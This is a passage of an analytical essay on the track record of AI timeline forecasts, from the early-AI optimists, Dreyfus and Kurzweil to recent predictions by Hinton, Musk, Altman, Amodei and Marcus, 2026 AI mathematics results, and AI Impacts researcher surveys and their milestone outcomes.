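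Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, separating researchers who work specifically on general intelligence from other AI researchers. Grace published the result:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict that AI was 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The tendency is strong among futurists and people who had chosen to work on AGI. Other AI researchers' predictions in that range are hard to call a cluster, since nearly as many of them put AI more than 75 years away.

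AI Impacts, the forecasting research project where Grace worked, also cleaned the collection. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the project removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and large surveys that had counted as one prediction each. It added a few predictions and ended with 65. The median predicted year stayed at 2030. The predicted wait was similar in predictions made before and after 2000, and its correlation with the date of the prediction was only 0.13.

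All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for all the predictions. That would happen by chance only once in 64 times. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a public prediction gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

So the habit of saying "about 20 years" survives in a weaker form, and it may not be a bias, since 20 years is a natural guess for something that seems neither close nor impossible. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts is more worried about who makes the predictions. It guesses that drawing on groups selected for optimism moves the median prediction about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements moves it by less than a decade.

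### When optimism was common

Muehlhauser reviewed the original texts and several histories of AI, and found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when some leading researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. Even then they may have been a minority. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore expected it after 2022, a forecast that has not yet been proved wrong.

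Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated the subject with Minsky and John McCarthy in 1961 and was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser thinks sceptics may have had less reason to publish, since most early AI papers don't mention timelines.

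After about 1973, experts rarely discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The collection of predictions that AI Impacts cleaned contains only three about human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on when computers would match the brain's estimated power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. The best-known example configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" on a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues that expectations were too high.

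This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that people in the field have promised human-level AI every year since 1956. Muehlhauser also shows why the collected predictions don't represent AI researchers in general. Of the 65, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

He tried to judge what he would have believed at the time. If he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have shared their optimism. He thinks he would have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours, though he admits that hindsight makes this impossible to know.

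### Hubert Dreyfus and the opposite mistake

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that AI research repeated a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that good chess programs were a long way off. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons.

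Dreyfus was wrong to treat those difficulties as a limit. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. In 1967 he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. Armstrong and colleagues consider him a remarkably good predictor who pushed his case to extremes.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Muehlhauser partly supports this, noting that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the explicit symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, his claim doesn't cover today's language models, which learn from data. But it is a weaker defense of what he said about chess, because Deep Blue searched through possible moves and used evaluation rules that people had largely written by hand.

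### How Kurzweil's predictions were graded

Kurzweil is one of the few early forecasters who made enough dated predictions to grade, though his 2029 date for human-level AI is still open. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them in random order, counting any that had come true by 2011 as correct.

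Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 27% were true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, while the other 11% were unable to classify the prediction. Counting true and weakly true together, 42% were correct. A second group of volunteers, working without randomisation, was harsher, rating 57% false or weakly false. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 out of 108 correct (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another.

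Part of the gap comes from what each grader counted. The lists differ in length, and Kurzweil's side added that even the predictions it marked wrong "were not all wrong". The nine volunteers were told to ask whether a statement would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds impressive afterwards. But borderline cases can't explain the whole gap, because the volunteers' figure would reach only 68% even if every "weakly false" and unclassifiable verdict counted as a hit.

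Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. But they think Kurzweil's self-assessment suggests that he doesn't learn much from his misses, and they advise trusting his model of exponential growth in computing more than his judgement. He did worse over a longer horizon. Armstrong later had volunteers grade the book's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false.

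### What follows from the failures

Every prediction that human-level AI would exist by a year now past has failed, at least on the demanding definitions. This is weaker evidence against later predictions than it seems, because all expired predictions of an event are wrong until it happens. If AGI were to arrive in 2028, a reviewer in 2027 would still find only failures, just as if AGI were a century away. A new prediction's resemblance to old failures is weak evidence for the same reason, since "in 20 years" was wrong in 1960 but is still open if someone said it in 2010. About half of the predictions that AI Impacts kept name 2030 or later.

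The long wait for AGI supports a low starting estimate of the chance that it will arrive soon. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, starts by assuming that every possible value of the yearly chance is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that named the field, *n* is 70, which gives about 4% for the next three years and 12% for the next ten. Expecting AGI by 2029 therefore requires strong evidence from another source. But the rule assumes AGI was as likely to arrive in 1960 as in 2026, so it isn't a reason to dismiss such evidence.

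Some of the founders of AI believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue won without doing so. This mistake is more useful to study than how often the founders were wrong, because people who now infer AGI from a mathematical proof are reasoning in a similar way. They need to explain why skill at proofs will carry over to other work when skill at chess did not.

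The failure of early predictions doesn't establish how much AI still lacks. In 1961 Shannon listed pattern recognition and judgement among the tasks that were unusually difficult for computers, and two years later he called the results of machine translation mediocre. Machines now recognise patterns and translate well, so a forecaster who now predicts that human-level AI will arrive soon starts from a different position from Simon's.

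A better test, from Armstrong and Sotala, is whether a forecast depends on "grind", meaning steady work of a known kind, or on an insight nobody has had yet. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. As an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was already more than 150 years old when they wrote. If AGI still needs such an insight, the founders' record is a reason to be very uncertain about when it will come, which could be sooner than expected as well as later.

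## Recent public predictions whose date has passed

Since 2016, company leaders and their critics have made many predictions about AI with deadlines of ten years or less, and most of those deadlines have passed. Predictions that AI would take over people's work have mostly failed or come true late. In mathematics, AI achieved more in 2026 than almost anyone had publicly predicted.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict |
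|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Wrong | High for 2021, moderate for 2026 |
| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Open, probably wrong | High |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Wrong | High |
| Gary Marcus, around the start of 2025 | 17 "high confidence" predictions | End of 2025 | 16 right, by his own count | Moderate, since several are vague |
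| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "We may see" AI agents "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Right for programming, wrong for most other work | Low, because of "may" |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong | High |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Wrong | Moderate, because of "may" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, probably wrong | Moderate |
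| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" systems that reach novel insights | End of 2026 | Right | High |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | Low, since OpenAI did the measuring |

### Radiologists, and AI smarter than any person

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Software did become very good at reading some scans. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found at least as many cancers as those who didn't, with 44% less reading work.

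But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His five-year prediction clearly failed. The ten-year version probably failed too, because radiologists do much more than read images, and in the Swedish trial the software worked alongside them. His narrower claim about image analysis may be true for some kinds of scan.

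Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Whether he was right depends on how one compares a machine with a person. If the machine only has to know more facts, in more subjects, than anyone alive, chatbots had probably met the standard before he made the prediction, which would make it trivial. If it has to match people at ordinary mental work, one failure is enough to refute him. In 2025 ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser, spent 14 minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu and failed.

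### Agents at work and the share of code written by AI

That example comes from *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that agents failed to do what OpenAI had promised. Altman had written that they might "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms in 2025. Newport complains that nobody built an equivalent of the coding agents for other kinds of work.

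Newport concedes that coding agents work, but says they became good "in previous years". In fact, Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May, so both count in Altman's favour. Altman was right about one part of the workforce, programmers, and Newport is right that the agents of 2025 couldn't do most office work. It is less clear whether they changed companies' output "materially", even in software.

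Amodei's prediction about code is easier to check because it has a number, though he didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research judged in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (around November 2025) that it had not come true, but called the situation "somewhat complicated". Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. About eight months after Amodei's last date, the company probably most eager to use Claude had not claimed 90%. The actual share could have been that high, but Anthropic would have had good reason to announce the higher number.

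Amodei was still much closer than someone who expected the share to stay low. At Anthropic it grew from almost nothing to four-fifths in little more than a year, although the share among programmers worldwide is probably lower.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much it helps. Redwood Research points out that in late 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the engineers said Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her time typing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and talking to colleagues. If AI did all the typing instantly, she would finish the same work in 70% of the time, a speed-up of about 43%. The gain can be larger if AI also takes over testing and planning.

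### Novel insights in 2026

Altman's prediction of "novel insights" looked weak in October 2025. According to a report reposted on SoylentNews, Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

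The first clear success came seven months later, in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said the model had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but thought no person should get credit for the solution itself.

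Benchmark scores are weaker evidence than proofs of open problems, which give mathematicians results they didn't have before. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI. A score that high shows skill, but the answers to those problems were already known.

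On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that such a flow can break down in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the example as a spiralling vortex that shrinks while its speed becomes infinite, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution in 88 hours. They spent another 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

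A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The paper is therefore a poor guide to the checked proof, although the result may still be correct.

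People also dispute how much of the idea was OpenAI's own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly using OpenAI's Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster's account that OpenAI told him its model had not looked up users' data, but didn't answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on his sessions. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger claim, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

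### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence for Altman's prediction because people did less of the work. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that each used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group counts as one solved problem, the model solved roughly 9% of the problems it was given.

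The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Altman's prediction still holds if only some of the results are correct and new.

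The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part above 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to other values of *s*. The places where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error grows roughly like *x*^θ. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every zero at exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, and so makes the error as small as it can be.

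Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrowed higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules them out in a strip of constant width, giving a θ below 1. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that this result, unlike most of the release, took more than a single prompt.

Human experts have worked through this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who called the implications "staggering", and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The model drew partly on techniques that these two mathematicians pioneered. Requiring an insight to contain a wholly new concept could rule out this proof, along with a great deal of admired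 human mathematics.

### Who has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the same day as the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code rather than a conventional paper. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct.

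*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks on Alpöge's proof. He used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors. Two separate tools then confirmed that his final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier claim under the same name. Several independent programs checked the logic, including two whose designers had formally proved that the programs cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these programs on an exported copy so that hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere.

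Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Hong Kong's unwire.hk in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verified theorems also cover a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, but not the broadest version. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong.

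The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Before it considers a prize, it requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those rules were written for proofs that people can read, and nobody yet understands this one. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's summary "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge says he has not mastered parts of the argument. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called releasing such a proof "frankly completely outrageous".

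The proof was also a joint effort. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, says this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the system. The proof is a greater achievement than the October results, but weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

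In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human was about to find such a proof. Within hours, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI and took a completely different approach. Conrey may therefore have been wrong about the theorem, though not about this way of proving it. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible, but other mathematicians are still working through it.

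### How far the verdict on "novel insights" extends

A third Millennium claim came in October, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations behind much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. A committee of five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results that OpenAI had not established. Both sides could be right, since the proof may contain no errors but establish a weaker theorem than the Clay Institute asked for.

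The evidence is thinner in the natural sciences. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). A Copenhagen group then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). No program can check who contributed the decisive idea in biology, so the claim is hard to count as evidence either way.

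Altman didn't limit his prediction to any field, so mathematics is enough to make it right. If "likely" meant 75%, his Brier score is about 0.06. The prediction was also bolder than it now seems, since Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, as a step towards the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities".

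Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This is a large qualification to the company's claim but doesn't refute it alone, because human interns also ask for help. An intervention could mean answering one question or rescuing a failed experiment, and the two imply very different levels of ability. OpenAI also chose the definition, the tasks and the threshold for success, so the announcement is better evidence that its agents have become useful than that the company met a demanding target on time.

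### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition, taken from an essay by Amodei, is a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. The system would also use a computer as a remote worker does, complete tasks that take days or weeks by itself, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

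Redwood Research turned this description into three tests. Powerful AI would be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The tests don't require enough computing power to do all of this everywhere at once. Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. It put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6%, mainly because the measured trends pointed to later dates.

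Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions, so Redwood worked backwards to what a person who believed the company should expect:

| Date | What AI would be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Complete most engineering tasks that take a day and make research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks and make engineers almost three times as fast |
| September 2026 | Complete most tasks that take many months and make engineers about five times as fast |
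| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Meet the full definition of powerful AI |

AI may have reached the first checkpoint on time. Redwood proposed estimating how well AI does on real engineering inside a company by halving METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. Half of 16 hours is a working day. Redwood had expected the trend to reach 16 hours only at the end of 2026, so its estimate of 6% assumed slower progress than occurred.

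The later checkpoints look much less likely. In September, OpenAI's research intern handled tasks lasting a few days, when the timeline required tasks lasting many months. Anthropic says that Claude led only about a quarter of its AI research work in August, far short of the virtually all research engineering predicted for the end of December. However, Amodei's essay listed proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, and AI now does this.

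Together, these facts probably justify an estimate above 6% but well below 50%. Mowshowitz's estimate of somewhat below 50% for fully automated AI research in 2027 supports the upper limit, since even more would have to happen, several months sooner, for Anthropic's prediction to come true.

A miss would count only modestly against Anthropic. The company never gave a probability, but Redwood assumes that "we expect" meant about 50%. Redwood itself gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving in time. Someone who trusted both forecasts equally beforehand should favour Redwood's by a little less than two to one if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and Anthropic's by more than eight to one if it does.

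### Sceptics who bet on little change

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his exams, and it earned a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later GPT-4 earned an A, and Caplan conceded that AI enthusiasts were right this time, after decades of false alarms. The single A didn't settle the bet, but Caplan had expected the progress made in those two months to take more than six years.

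His mistake is easy to see because he named a test, a grade and a date. Marcus's reported score of sixteen out of seventeen for 2025 is harder to interpret. In the post where he reports it, he writes that no system solved more than four of the ten tasks in his wager with Miles Brundage. Anyone who accepts the tasks' definitions can check this. He also writes that language models "still aren't reliable", that the economics "look dubious" and that "many would agree" that scaling has reached diminishing returns. A grader could accept these three statements in almost any circumstances because they don't specify an error rate, a level of profit or a number of people.

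Most of these are also predictions that something would not change much within a year, which is usually a safe bet. If each of 17 such predictions independently had a 90% chance of being right, a person with no special insight would get at least 16 right about 48% of the time. Marcus may well have more insight, but his count isn't enough to show it. A fairer test would be to ask other forecasters for probabilities beforehand and give him more credit for being right where they disagreed with him.

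Cautious words protect optimists in the same way. If Altman's "may" about agents meant a 30% chance, a complete miss would give him a Brier score of only 0.09, but if it meant 80%, his score would be 0.64. Critics usually grade him as if he meant 80%, and he can always reply that he meant 30%.

One of Marcus's predictions for 2026 is also worded in a way that makes it hard to prove wrong. He wrote that people would come to know 2025 as the year of the peak AI bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall". On 19 November 2026 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. That looks like strong evidence against a peak in 2025, but Marcus had allowed for further rises and set no date by which prices must fall.

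## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them. Surveys reduce the resulting selection bias by putting the same question to everyone in a defined group, including researchers who would never have volunteered a date. The best-known series on human-level AI comes from AI Impacts, which also cleaned the collection of historical predictions. It asks published AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will become feasible.

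| Survey | Whose authors it invited | Replies | Year HLMI reaches a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two machine learning conferences | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | The same six | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 18 |

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of those recipients answered at least one question. After a small trial, AI Impacts offered every respondent $50.

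The figures for the latest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from about 10%, and excluded the people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The responses behind the 2042 date therefore predate the coding agents of 2025 and the mathematical proofs of 2026.

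### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about HLMI in two ways. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and give a probability for each. Both methods should produce the same curve, but in 2023 the respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced a combined estimate of 2047.

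Adamczewski (2024) also points out, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves. These choices matter more when the combined curve is shallow. The 2023 curve rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year, so a method that lowered the probabilities by ten points would delay the headline date by roughly five years.

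The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2023 the respondents who were asked about every occupation gave a combined date of 2116, 69 years later than those asked about every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and Portfolio's figures for December 2024 (2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations) are 56 years apart.

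Besides the possibility that only the word "occupations" made people think of physical work, Grace and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is that respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption when asked about tasks, but not when asked about occupations. This probably explains little of the gap. Respondents put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies perhaps 30% by 2037, but they put the chance for occupations by 2037 at only 10%. For the assumption to explain that difference, they would have to expect a disaster to prevent two out of three such breakthroughs within 14 years.

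Respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. It is easier to imagine a machine that can operate on patients than a hospital without surgeons.

The order of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job makes full automation seem further off. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own field and the one in which AI has since advanced fastest.

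Asking the same people both questions, in random order and with identical instructions, would help separate these explanations. If the gap disappeared, the instructions and examples would be the likely cause. If it remained, the respondents must understand the two words differently.

A journalist could therefore have truthfully reported 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey as the researchers' 50% date for machines that outperform people at everything. The survey shows that many researchers considered HLMI within a few decades a serious possibility, but it is poor evidence for any particular year. Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions has stayed almost the same.

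### How the predicted milestones turned out

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. About 250 people gave a forecast for each task, and some of those forecasts can already be checked.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Plausibly met | Is "met" disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Hardly |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | 2025–26 | Somewhat, since the evidence is indirect |
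| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2023 | By 2028 | 2025–26 | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not met | No |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Not clearly met | Yes, over "high-quality" |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | A little, over the human share of the work |
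| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | Yes, over acceptance and human guidance |

The predicted date for AI writing a high-school essay comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey. GPT-4 got an A on Bryan Caplan's economics exam in early 2023, which suggests that AI could write such an essay by then.

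The verdicts on the website and on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use) are based on the general abilities of coding agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, but that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A critic could reasonably ask to see an agent build a payment site that handles real money safely.

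The forecast about a machine learning paper is harder to judge. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and university researchers that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the conferences that host them, and one success does not show how often the system fails.

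The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis are strong evidence that AI can produce publishable theorems. Whether the last milestone has been met depends more on how it is defined, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards that proof. The true dates may be slightly earlier than those in the table, because the survey can count a task as feasible up to a year before anyone builds the system.

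The forecast dates tended to be too late, but the table exaggerates this. A forecast with a median date of 2045 can't be shown to be too optimistic in 2026, because the milestone has either been met early or is still open. Some forecasts probably were too optimistic. When researchers reconsidered 32 of the tasks between 2022 and 2023, they moved 21 dates earlier and 11 later.

Respondents in 2023 put six tasks more than ten years away, with median waits of 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. If the chance of success were the same every year, a task with a median wait of 22 years would have a 9% chance of being done within three years. Adding the chances for all six tasks gives roughly 0.7 expected successes by late 2026. The actual number is one or two, depending on the verdict on the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests the forecasts were somewhat too slow, though two successes in mathematics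 would be related and so should count as closer to one surprise than two.

The respondents also got the order of events wrong, which is stronger evidence against their judgement. They expected a machine to wire a house five years before one proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. Proving such theorems and solving the unsolved problems were the two tasks they had put furthest away. If they had only been too cautious about AI in general, their dates would all have been too late but in roughly the right order. They seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard the work is for people.

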